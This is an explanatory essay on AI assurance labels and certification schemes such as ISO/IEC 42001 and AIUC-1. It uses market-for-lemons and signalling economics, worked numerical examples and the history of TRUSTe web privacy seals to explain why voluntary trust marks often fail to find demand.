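# Why Voluntary AI Assurance Labels and Trust Marks Often Fail to Find Demand

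## What an AI assurance label is and who is meant to rely on it

An AI assurance label, or trust mark, is a visible sign that an outside body has checked an AI system, the company that runs it, or a person who works with it against published requirements. It may be a badge on a website or a certificate that a supplier emails to a customer's purchasing department. Most of these labels are voluntary, so a company can legally sell its product without one.

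"AI assurance" is a broader term than "label". *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a survey of the British market by the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), uses it for all the tools and techniques for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. DSIT estimated that 524 firms were selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, mainly as advice and training or as software for testing AI systems. It found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance there at the time. Labels are a small, new part of this market, and they face a particular difficulty because a company buys a label mainly so that someone else will believe it.

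### Who does the checking

The field's vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body that writes technical standards for most industries. ISO works with the IEC on electrical and digital standards, which is why many standards carry both names. Their standard ISO/IEC 17000, available in a Slovenian national edition (SIST, 2020), sorts checks by who carries them out.

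Suppose a bank is considering buying a customer-service chatbot. If the vendor tests the chatbot and publishes the results, that is a first-party assessment. If the bank sends its own staff to review the vendor's records, that is a second-party assessment, because the bank intends to use the chatbot. If a firm that neither supplies the chatbot nor has any use for it does the work, the assessment is third-party. An outside consultant who works under the vendor's control is still doing first-party work, and an outside auditor who works under the bank's control is doing second-party work.

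Attestation means deciding that the evidence shows the requirements are met and issuing a statement saying so, which other people can then use. A vendor's attestation about its own product is called a declaration, and an independent body's is called a certification. There is no term for an attestation by the customer, perhaps because a customer that has satisfied itself doesn't need to inform anyone else. An attestation is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so if the chatbot goes wrong, the bank must look to its contract or the general law for a remedy.

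Third-party certification is a written statement, by a body independent of both seller and customer, that something meets a published standard. The firm or person seeking the certificate is the applicant, and the body that audits the applicant and issues the certificate is the certifier. The relying party is whoever acts on the result, whether a customer, an insurer, an investor, a regulator or a member of the public. Companies sometimes announce that they have certified themselves. *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017) rejects such claims and accepts only certificates from independent, accredited certifiers. It was published by the International Accreditation Forum, then the world association of the bodies that check certifiers. ISO agrees on independence but is less strict about accreditation. It advises companies to look for an accredited certifier, but adds that accreditation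 is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate can cover a product, an organisation's way of working or a person, and these are easy to confuse. In a restaurant, a laboratory can test the soup, an inspector can check whether the kitchen logs its refrigerator temperatures and acts on bad readings, and the cook can hold a diploma. Each is useful, but the diploma is no evidence about the refrigerator, and a kitchen that keeps a good log can still serve bad soup.

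The best-known certificate in AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, which covers how an organisation runs its processes but not how well its products perform. Under the standard, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points out that such a certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT or rule out misuse of Anthropic's Claude.

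A management system certificate provides limited evidence even about an organisation's processes. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015), the standard for bodies that certify management systems, describes certification as demonstrating that the system conforms to specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and works in practice. The organisation sets those objectives itself. ISO also notes that an audit does not guarantee complete conformity, because auditors examine only samples.

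A certificate covers only the products, sites and activities within its scope. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for parts of their AI operations, as Bologa notes. Scope matters just as much when the certificate is for a product. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the auditors examined. Zeltser warns that if the scope is only "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the customer actually uses.

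### From the standard to the mark

Four parties stand between a written rule and the reader of a badge, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a convenient case to follow through.

A joint committee of ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023. ISO sells the text, but it does not audit anyone or issue certificates, and it forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. It charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard with additional rules for those who certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

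Certifiers are in turn assessed by a higher, usually national, accreditation body, which formally recognises that they operate according to international standards. In Britain this body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). In November 2025 the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2025) announced that it had become the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, alongside an accreditation from the Dutch equivalent. UKAS vouched for BSI's competence, impartiality and consistency as a certifier, but did not examine the AI systems of BSI's clients. Its assessors do, however, accompany a certifier on a visit to a real client and watch the whole audit.

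The certifier pays for this scrutiny. Under a memorandum agreed by the British business department (DBT, 2023), UKAS may charge fees to cover its costs. In a worked example from UKAS's *Accreditation costs*, a small certifier in a narrow field (small-scale energy generation) pays £1,796 to apply, about £11,400 for the initial assessment and about £10,200 in each of the next three years, at 2026–27 prices. These fees are minor for a large auditing company but a noticeable expense for a newcomer with a handful of clients.

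The applicant picks the certifier, signs a contract with it and pays its fee, an arrangement called the applicant-pays model. The auditors gather evidence and record any nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. The certifier then decides whether to grant the certificate, and it returns later for surveillance audits and recertification. ISO's rules for certifiers list the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality, along with intimidation, such as a threat to replace the certifier. A certifier must document such threats and show how it eliminates or reduces them. In extreme cases it must refuse the work, for example when the applicant is its wholly owned subsidiary.

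The relying party, at the end of the chain, sees the mark. A careful relying party can look up the certificate in IAF CertSearch, an international database, to confirm that it is valid. The evidence behind the certificate is harder to get. A certifier must disclose whether a certificate is in force, but it must keep its client's confidential information private, because otherwise no client would share its files.

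ISO's list of parties with an interest in certification includes the certifiers' clients, those clients' customers, government authorities, non-governmental organisations and the general public. ISO defines a certification audit as independent of both the client and the parties that rely on the certificate, but only the client pays the certifier directly. The client is seldom the party that needs the information, since a company usually knows its own systems better than a visiting auditor will. The customers and citizens who know least about those systems have no say in who the auditor is or how thorough the audit is.

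### Three meanings of "demand"

Whether a label finds demand depends on how one measures demand. A certifier will naturally count uptake, the number of firms that apply. Customer demand means that buyers ask for the mark or pay more for a product that carries it. A regulator may care about neither and want to know whether the label leaves the public better protected.

Ardent, an invented company, sells software that ranks jobseekers for employers. A rival has put a certification badge on its website, so Ardent's sales director decides to get one too. Ardent limits the certificate to its customer-support chatbot, for which the paperwork is already in order, hires a certifier and passes an honest audit. It puts the badge on its home page, though no customer asked for it and none pays more because of it. Because no auditor examined the ranking software, it continues to mark people down for gaps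 in their employment. Nobody has lied or broken a rule. If two hundred companies do the same, the certifier can report that its scheme is flourishing, even though there is no customer demand for it and no jobseeker is better off.

Customer demand for a label can also grow without the public being any better protected. Ardent's customers might start to insist on the badge, and it would still not cover the ranking software.

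Real motives for buying assurance look somewhat like Ardent's. DSIT's economic analysis of the British market suggested that most users of AI assurance seek it to reduce risks to their reputation. That finding covers assurance of every kind, of which certificates are a small part, but there is no obvious reason certificates would be an exception. DSIT also found that consumers' purchases give businesses no clear signal about which risks matter. Its focus groups were more encouraging for makers of labels. When participants judged whether to trust a technology, they looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a kitemark (the British term for a quality mark), and they distrusted assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. But there were only 35 participants, and people who say they look for a mark may not pay extra for it.

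### The main schemes

The AI certificates now on offer differ in what they cover and in who stands behind them.

- ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation's management of AI. Its holders include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM.
- AIUC-1, which a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, concerns AI agents. The company writes the rules, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors (the first was Schellman, an established certifier) and sells insurance for the agents.
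- IEEE CertifAIEd comes from the engineers' association of that name. IEEE offers it as an assessment of the ethics of an AI product, with a certificate and a mark for those that pass.
- The Swiss Digital Trust Label is for digital services and their users. A Geneva foundation launched it in 2022, added AI criteria in 2024 and handed it over the next year to the firm that had been auditing it, according to SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025).
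- Practitioner credentials certify people. IEEE has one under the CertifAIEd name, with training that typically costs 1,083 euros. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of existing credentials in AI assurance as difficult to ascertain.

Companies are already adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which Bologa calls AI's first global trust mark, so the common claim that voluntary labels of this sort fail because nobody wants them is not true of that standard. It is harder to explain why companies apply for one certificate and ignore another, and when certification benefits the customers and the public who are supposed to rely on it.

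## When a certificate pays for itself

A company applies for a voluntary certificate when it expects the certificate to bring in more than it costs. How much it brings in depends on what customers think of sellers with a certificate and sellers without one. Economists have studied this question since 1970, mostly through the examples of used cars, job applicants and boxes of fruit, and their results apply fairly directly to AI labels.

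### Hidden quality

Good products can be driven out of a market when customers can't tell them from bad ones before they pay. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated this with used cars. An owner knows from experience whether the car is a lemon, meaning a bad one, but a buyer doesn't. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on offer. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average. Buyers then offer less, and owners of middling cars drop out too.

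In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should sell. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, so a buyer will pay no more than 0.75. At a price of 0.75, the average quality drops to 0.375, and a buyer will pay only about 0.56. At any price, buyers will pay only three quarters of what sellers ask.

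This is adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy cover at a high premium are those who expect to fall ill. If an auditor checks carelessly, its certificate likewise attracts the applicants whom customers would most like to avoid.

Akerlof listed several institutions that ease the problem: guarantees, brand names, hotel and restaurant chains, and licences and diplomas. A certificate for an AI system has to compete with all of these. Akerlof also noted that such private institutions tend to be large, and that the resulting concentrations of power can cause their own harm.

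### Signals that only good sellers can afford

Safe and unsafe sellers can both announce that their products are safe. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a visible act can help buyers tell them apart. The sellers in Spence's model are workers, some worth 1 to an employer and some worth 2, and the employer can't tell which are which before hiring. Both kinds can buy education, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones a half, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. If the threshold is between 1 and 2 units, reaching it costs a less productive worker more than 1 and a more productive worker less than 1. Only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer is right to believe that it indicates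 productivity, and nobody has a reason to change what they do.

The education in this example teaches nothing useful, and it works as a signal only because better workers can get it more easily. Spence showed that without such a difference, no signal can separate good from bad. A badge that every firm can get for the same money and effort is therefore worthless as a signal. With certificates, the auditor has to create this difference. The fee may be the same for everyone, but an unsafe firm should expect to fail more often, or to spend more on repairs before it can pass. How much more depends on the certifier's stringency, meaning how likely it is to refuse applicants that do not meet the standard.

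Signalling can also be wasteful. Raising the education threshold from 1.1 units to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and only raises the cost for the productive ones. If the two groups are of equal size, every worker would earn 1.5 without education, while a productive worker who studies ends up with less than 1.5 after subtracting the cost. All of them would prefer that the signal didn't exist, but a productive worker who stopped studying alone would end up with even less. Spence also found an equilibrium in which everyone gets the same education because employers assume that anyone without it is unproductive, so employers can't use it to tell workers apart. A badge could become standard in an industry in the same way.

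### Why silence should look bad

Two papers from 1981 suggest that sellers of good products need little outside pressure to disclose their quality. In Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a seller offers a box of 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can stay silent but can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards and demand the money back. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples in the box therefore does best by stating the true number.

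Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. In the process economists call unravelling, the best seller discloses to stand out, the next best then has the same reason to do so, and so on down to the worst.

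In this argument, a certificate makes a claim provable. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't check. The claim "Our hiring software is fair" is closer to the doctor's boast. Grossman showed that when proof is too expensive, a seller can offer a warranty against some failure that the buyer will be able to see. A warranty works better for a car than for Ardent's ranking software, because an employer may never find out that the software rejected the best candidate.

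The same reasoning is a defence of the applicant-pays model. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compared certification paid for by sellers with certification paid for by buyers. A missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide if sellers pay for certification, but buyers can infer nothing about the product from it if they pay themselves.

If unravelling worked in practice, every safe AI company would already have proved its safety and customers would shun the rest. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) surveyed the evidence and found that sellers often don't disclose their quality. Before American law required fat content on food labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings left it off, although printing it would have cost them very little. Once the law required it, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so customers had evidently not been assuming the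 worst about unlabelled dressings. About half of America's health maintenance organisations, a type of medical insurer, voluntarily reported their quality through a national committee. Some had their quality measured and then told the committee not to publish the results, so cost can't have been the main obstacle.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the unravelling result, and most of them fit AI products poorly. Quality must run along a single scale, sellers must know their own quality, disclosure must be free, and customers must all want the same thing and be willing to pay for more of it. Customers must also know the range of quality on the market and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. A company that trains a large AI model doesn't fully know how the model will behave, and few customers know how good the typical model is. Milgrom identified a further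 weakness, which is that a seller will pick the most favourable facts if a buyer can take in only a few. An AI company with forty test results can leave out the worst ones without saying anything false if the customer will read only three.

### What a monopoly certifier reveals

An independent certifier could in principle solve these problems by testing everyone and publishing the results. But Lizzeri (1999) found in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* that, in the class of markets studied, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can still collect much of the value that trade creates.

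An extreme case shows how a certifier can profit by revealing nothing. Suppose 60% of firms sell a safe product worth 100 to a customer, the other 40% sell an unsafe one worth 60, and customers can't tell which is which. Without a certifier, they pay the average, which is 84. Now a certifier offers a badge to any firm that pays, without testing anything. If customers believe only an unsafe firm would go without the badge, a firm that refuses it can charge just 60. A firm with the badge can still charge 84, because customers know nearly every firm has one. The certifier can therefore charge each firm almost 24 per unit sold. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, set out a version of this case and concluded that such certification extracts money without creating any value. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that nobody needs to bribe a certifier that reveals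 nothing.

Less extreme certifiers also have reasons to be vague. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) found that a profit-maximising certifier that charges everyone a flat fee will group weaker sellers with stronger ones, because weak sellers wouldn't pay for a certificate that exposed them. Voluntary labels tend to be coarse. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American labels for household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that a product has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide gives the product's energy use and expected running cost.

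These results depend on their assumptions. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. His monopoly model treats the quality of each product as fixed. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose quality in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, and found that a certifier raises it, though not as far as full information would. In Celik and Strausz's model, the monopolist gets sellers to reveal everything they privately know, because it can charge for that, but it holds back on tests that would discover something new. If this is right, certificates are most likely to leave out facts that the seller doesn't know either, and with AI these could be the important ones.

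Lizzeri's model of a monopoly certifier fits the ISO/IEC 42001 market poorly, because several competing bodies certify firms to that standard. The structure of AIUC-1 is closer to the model, since one company sets the rules and issues the certificates. But a certifier's incentive to be vague is not evidence that a particular certificate is uninformative.

### The applicant's condition

From the applicant's side the question is simpler. A firm like Ardent should apply if

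*units sold × share of customers who check × price premium × chance of passing > cost of certification.*

Only customers who check count, because the others pay the same with or without the badge. The chance of passing comes in because the auditor charges for a failed audit too. The cost covers the fee, staff time and any changes the firm makes in order to pass. The price premium is the extra amount that a customer who checks will pay a certified seller:

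*premium = (belief in certified sellers − belief in uncertified sellers) × (value of a safe product − value of an unsafe one).*

"Belief" means the probability that customers assign to such a seller being safe. The formula assumes that customers pay what they think a product is worth and that the badge affects the price but not the number of sales. If the badge increases sales instead, the profit on the extra sales replaces the premium and the reasoning stays the same.

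In the market described above, 60% of firms are safe and a safe product is worth 40 more than an unsafe one. The auditor passes 90% of the safe firms that apply and 30% of the unsafe ones. Each firm sells 10,000 units, and certification costs 60,000.

Suppose first that only safe firms apply. Of every 100 firms, the 60 safe ones apply, 54 pass and 6 fail. Customers can be certain that a certified firm is safe. The uncertified firms are the 6 that failed and the 40 unsafe ones that never applied, so 6 in 46, or about 13%, are safe. Customers therefore believe a certified firm is about 87 percentage points more likely to be safe than an uncertified one, and 87% of 40 gives a premium of about 34.8.

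If 5% of customers check, a safe firm can expect to earn 10,000 × 0.05 × 34.8 × 0.9, or about 15,700, from an application that costs 60,000, so no firm applies. If half of customers check, a safe firm expects about 156,500 and applies. An unsafe firm, with its 30% chance of passing, expects about 52,200 and does not apply, so only safe firms earn the badge, as customers assume.

If the auditor becomes laxer and passes 60% of unsafe applicants, an unsafe firm could expect to gain about 104,300 at a premium of 34.8, so unsafe firms start to apply. Each one that passes makes the certificate less believable, and the premium falls until it reaches 20, where an unsafe firm's expected gain is 60,000. By then, about 83% of unsafe firms have applied, and 27% of certificate holders are unsafe.

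| Customers who check | Unsafe applicants who pass | Premium | Safe firm expects | Unsafe firm expects | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 34.8 (if safe firms applied) | 15,700 | 5,200 | Nobody |
| 50% | 30% | 34.8 | 156,500 | 52,200 | Safe firms |
| 50% | 60% | 20.0 | 90,000 | 60,000 | Safe firms and most unsafe ones |
| 100% | 30% | 25.7 | 231,000 | 77,000 | Everyone |

The last row shows that publicising a label can make it less reliable. The stricter auditor keeps unsafe firms away only while the share of customers who check stays between about 19% and 58%. Below that range the badge isn't worth the fee, and above it the badge is worth so much that unsafe firms apply even with a 30% chance of passing. When every customer checks, all the unsafe firms apply and 18% of certificate holders are unsafe. The auditor therefore needs to be stricter when more customers check.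 Cutting the fee to attract applicants can also draw in unsafe firms. At a fee of 20,000, with half of customers checking, all of them would apply.

These figures illustrate Spence's requirement. A safe firm with a 90% pass rate spends about 66,700 on average for each certificate it obtains. An unsafe firm spends an average of 200,000 under the strict auditor and 100,000 under the lax one. The fee per audit is the same in every case, so the differences come entirely from how often the auditor refuses a certificate.

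Even a successful scheme may not make certified firms much richer. Before anyone offered certificates, a safe firm could charge 84. With half of customers checking and the strict auditor in place, it can charge those customers 100 if it passes and about 65 if it fails. After paying for certification, it is only about 2,600 better off than it would be without the scheme. The firm applies because the scheme has made going without a badge so costly. Unsafe firms lose about 94,000 each, and the auditor collects 60,000 from every safe firm. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim study this effect on uncertified goods and find that it can cause the uncertified market to collapse and leave society worse off. Certification is worthwhile only if it helps customers choose better or gives firms a reason to become safer, and the example leaves out both benefits.

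### Four ways in which demand fails

The simplest reason a label fails is that customers don't check it. Dranove and Jin report an estimate by Jin and Sorensen that published health plan ratings led 0.7% of retired US federal employees to choose a different plan. Those who switched gained about $160 a year each, but averaged over all the retirees, the ratings were worth $1.11. Most people kept the plan they had, although the information was free and concerned their own health. A prominent mark can make checking easier. After Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants in 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, largely because restaurants and home cooks became cleaner. But the county, unlike a voluntary certifier, could require a bad restaurant to display its grade.

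Sometimes customers do check the mark, but it doesn't change their decision. By Dranove and Jin's definition, information is worth the difference between the product a customer chooses with it and the one they would have chosen without it. If the two are the same, the information is worth nothing, however reassuring it may be. If only one vendor's ranking software is compatible with an employer's payroll system, the employer will buy it with or without a badge. A badge also can't help anyone choose among five shortlisted vendors if they all have it. The choices of heart patients in New York largely fit this definition. Highly ranked hospitals didn't appear to gain many patients from the state's published rankings, but patient numbers did change at hospitals whose rank differed from what people had believed.

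A known brand may already supply the trust that a certificate is meant to provide. Akerlof observed that chain restaurants cluster along highways between cities because travellers, unlike locals, have no other way to judge the food. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) found a similar pattern on eBay's British site, where a "top rated seller" badge did more for sellers with short track records than for those with long ones. In the worked example, if customers are already 95% sure that a famous firm is safe, certification can add at most 2 to its price. If half of customers check, a firm selling 10,000 units would expect to gain 9,000.

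Whether a certificate is worth buying also depends on how much a firm sells. If the same famous firm sells a million units, it can expect 900,000 from that premium of 2, far more than a fee of 60,000. An unknown newcomer could charge the full 34.8 more but, if it sells only 1,000 units, would expect less than 16,000. Unless the fee rises in step with sales, the firms that most need a certificate may be the least able to afford it, while large firms can buy one for a very small advantage.

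The hardest failure to fix occurs when the harm falls on people who are not customers, as it does on jobseekers in Ardent's case. Suppose the safe version of the software is worth 40 more in total than the unsafe one to everyone affected, but only 5 of that goes to the employer, perhaps through slightly better hires. The premium then drops from 34.8 to about 4.3. Even if every employer checked, a safe vendor would expect to gain only about 39,000 from a certificate that costs 60,000.

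Publicity could help in the first case, and a better-designed mark might help in the second. Neither helps here, because the employers already understand the badge and have little reason to pay for it. Akerlof noted that where private and social returns differ, government intervention may leave everyone better off. For Ardent's jobseekers, that could mean a law that makes employers pay for unfair rejections, so that they share the jobseekers' interest in safe software. Many of the harms that people fear from AI also fall on someone other than the buyer, such as fraud against strangers or an accident affecting people who never used the system.

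### The waiting problem

Even a label that would work once it was common may never become common, because firms and customers each wait for the other to act first. Ardent's sales director would gladly get certified once employers began asking about certification in their tenders, but employers see no point in asking when nearly every bidder would be disqualified.

A version of this problem arises in the worked example even if the share of customers who check stays fixed. When no firm has a badge, nobody thinks worse of a firm without one, and any seller can charge 84. The first certified firm can charge at most 100, a premium of 16. Once every safe firm has applied, the price for uncertified firms falls to about 65 and the premium rises to 34.8. Suppose that 30% of customers check. A safe firm that applies alone expects to earn 43,200 from the premium, which doesn't cover the 60,000 fee,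 but if all the safe firms apply, each expects about 93,900. Having no certified firms and having every safe firm certified are both stable outcomes when between about 19% and 42% of customers check.

Customers may also doubt an unfamiliar badge. If half of them check but are only 90% sure that the first holder is safe, the holder's premium drops to 12 and its expected gain to 54,000, so it too will wait.

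Spence explained why experience may not correct employers who underrate a qualification. If no worker acquires the qualification as a result, the employers never meet anyone who could prove them wrong. Spence called it a "lower level equilibrium trap" when a group is stuck in such an outcome, because the market by itself keeps the group there. Similarly, if nobody holds an AI label, there can be no record showing that certified products have fewer accidents.

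Elfenbein and colleagues found that eBay's badge had a stronger effect in categories where relatively few other sellers held it, whereas in the worked example the premium grows as more firms join. A rare badge stands out, and eBay shoppers could see it without asking. That advantage is much weaker for a new AI certificate that a purchasing department has never heard of. A gatekeeper, meaning a party that can deny uncertified firms access to a market, contract or insurance policy, can end the waiting by making many firms apply at once.

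### The cost of putting weaknesses in writing

A company deciding whether a certificate is worthwhile has to consider legal risk as well as the auditor's fee. An audit produces a written list of nonconformities, which a court can generally order the certifier to disclose despite its duty of confidentiality. If Ardent's auditor notes in March that nobody has tested the ranking software for age bias, and a rejected job applicant of 58 sues in November, the applicant's lawyer will want that note because it suggests that Ardent knew of the gap and kept selling the software. Without the audit, Ardent might have argued that it didn't know.

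A small increase in legal risk can outweigh the whole benefit of certification. In the example with the strict auditor and half of customers checking, a safe firm gains about 96,500 from certification after paying for it. If the paperwork adds one percentage point to the firm's chance of losing a lawsuit for 10 million, the expected cost is 100,000, and the firm is better off not applying. A record of careful audits can also help a defendant by showing that it took reasonable care. It is hard to know how often fear of lawsuits deters firms from applying, since companies seldom announce that they decided against an audit.

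A firm that worries about disclosure may also choose to learn less about its own product. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell in which laws that require sellers to disclose whatever they find can lead them to investigate less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. An AI company that expects its test results to come out in court has the same reason to test less.

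Disclosure by one firm can also hurt its whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, none of which wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others. A company that advertises its AI agent as certified against leaking customers' data reminds customers that AI agents can leak data, and some customers may decide not to use an agent at all.

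A moderate legal cost from audits could even make a certificate more informative. Auditors have more weaknesses to record at an unsafe firm, so the legal risk deters unsafe firms more than safe ones. Spence's signals need this kind of difference in cost. But auditors find problems at almost every firm, and a safe firm with large assets may have more to lose in court than an unsafe firm with few.

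## Privacy seals on the web and auditors paid by those they audit

AI labels have a close precedent in the privacy seals that websites began to display in the late 1990s. Shoppers had no way of knowing whether the owner of an unfamiliar website would sell the home address they typed in. Several organisations offered to examine websites' privacy practices and let those that passed display a seal. Researchers have since studied which websites bought the seals, whether shoppers responded to them and how carefully the certifiers checked.

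### Three early seals

TRUSTe became the best known of these certifiers. It began as a Californian non-profit in June 1997, according to *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) traces TRUSTe to a group of reputable companies that preferred private certification to the privacy regulation the FTC was then threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules. Avoiding regulation therefore gave the first holders a reason to want the seal that had little to do with shoppers.

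According to a press account that Edelman cites, TRUSTe at first required only that a website have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. It later required members to disclose what information they collected and how they used it, and to take part in a complaints process called Watchdog. It relied mainly on websites' own descriptions of their practices. Some of its rules repeated what others already required. Federal law already required marketing emails to offer a way to unsubscribe, and the card networks already required encryption of card numbers. The seal cost up to $7,999 a year, depending on the applicant. The number of websites holding it rose from 28 in January 1998 to 1,467 two years later, then stayed between about 1,170 and 1,550 until 2006. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, added seals for mobile apps and cloud services, and took the name TrustArc in 2017.

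The Better Business Bureau, a network of local organisations that handle complaints about American businesses, ran a rival to TRUSTe called BBBOnline. Its privacy seal cost up to $7,000 a year, almost as much as TRUSTe's, but was harder to get. An applicant had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and comply with about three dozen privacy rules. A backlog of applications built up, and BBBOnline had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman counted them. It then closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few websites had joined. BBBOnline also ran a seal for general reliability, which had about fifty thousand members and involved much less scrutiny of each.

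The American and Canadian accounting institutes launched the third seal, WebTrust, in 1997. A licensed accountant examined how a website disclosed its business practices, processed orders and protected customers' information, and repeated the examination regularly. This was a full audit at an accountant's rates, and few online shops bought one. WebTrust survived because the companies that issue the digital certificates behind the padlock in a web browser buy its audits. Browser makers such as Microsoft and Mozilla won't trust an issuer without a WebTrust audit or a recognised equivalent.

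### Edelman's test

A seal is informative only if trustworthy websites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, derived this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and tested it on about half a million of the most visited websites.

Edelman used data from the company SiteAdvisor as an independent measure of which websites deserved trust. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites automatically, entered a fresh email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It installed each website's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned them for spyware. It also looked for excessive pop-ups, scams and links to other bad sites.

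| Websites in the sample | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's members were more than twice as likely as other websites to be untrustworthy. About 0.17% of trustworthy websites carried the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so the seal did not meet Edelman's condition. A shopper who knew these figures would have trusted a website slightly less on seeing the seal, although nearly 95% of certified websites were trustworthy. Adverse selection predicts this pattern when a certifier checks too little.

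Some members were poor candidates for a privacy seal. Direct Revenue made advertising software that could disguise itself as a printer driver and reinstall itself after users removed it. MaxMoolah offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partners' offers. In one test, an email address given to MaxMoolah received 485 messages a week.

Websites that apply for seals tend to be complicated, and a site with downloads and sign-up forms can fail an automated test in more ways than a page of text can. This may explain part of the difference, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only websites with forms or downloads. The gap narrowed, but the estimates still imply that TRUSTe's members were roughly one and a half times as likely as similar websites to be untrustworthy. The doubling also applies only to members among the most visited sites. Of all 1,554 TRUSTe members in January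 2006, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

SiteAdvisor's ratings also measured something other than privacy. TRUSTe's website seal did not limit how many emails a member could send or restrict adware in its downloads, so a website could follow every TRUSTe rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answered that most people read a seal as a general sign of good conduct and care about the behaviour SiteAdvisor measured. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses. A study by LaRose and Rifon, which Edelman cites, avoids both problems. They scored 200 websites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites.

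Edelman also applied the recent ratings to old membership lists to see how the membership had changed. None of the 28 members from January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of the members from January 2000 and 3.4% of those from 2006. Because the ratings describe recent behaviour, this trend can't show how websites behaved in 1998, but it suggests that TRUSTe built its reputation on respectable early members and later certified worse companies.

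BBBOnline's privacy seal did better, as one would expect of a stricter certifier. Three of its 287 members failed SiteAdvisor's tests, whereas about seven would have failed at the rate of other websites. The apparent advantage of strict checking is therefore a difference of about four websites, which was not statistically significant.

### TRUSTe's answer

TRUSTe responded in September 2006, after Edelman's findings had begun to circulate, with a blog post that called its process rigorous (TRUSTe, 2006). It wrote that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every website had to change its policies, its practices or the site itself before it could carry the seal.

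TRUSTe's 12% failure rate does not show whether its checks worked. Whether or not they did, its applicants were worse than the average website, unless many of them turned bad after passing. Of every 100 applicants, 88 passed. If 5.4% of those were untrustworthy, as in Edelman's sample, that makes about five. If all 12 failures were untrustworthy too, TRUSTe caught most of the bad applicants, but 17 of the original 100 were bad, almost seven times the share among websites in general. If TRUSTe instead turned websites away more or less at random, its checks were worthless, and about five in 100 applicants were bad, which is still above average. TRUSTe also did not explain how many of the 12% it had refused and how many had given up.

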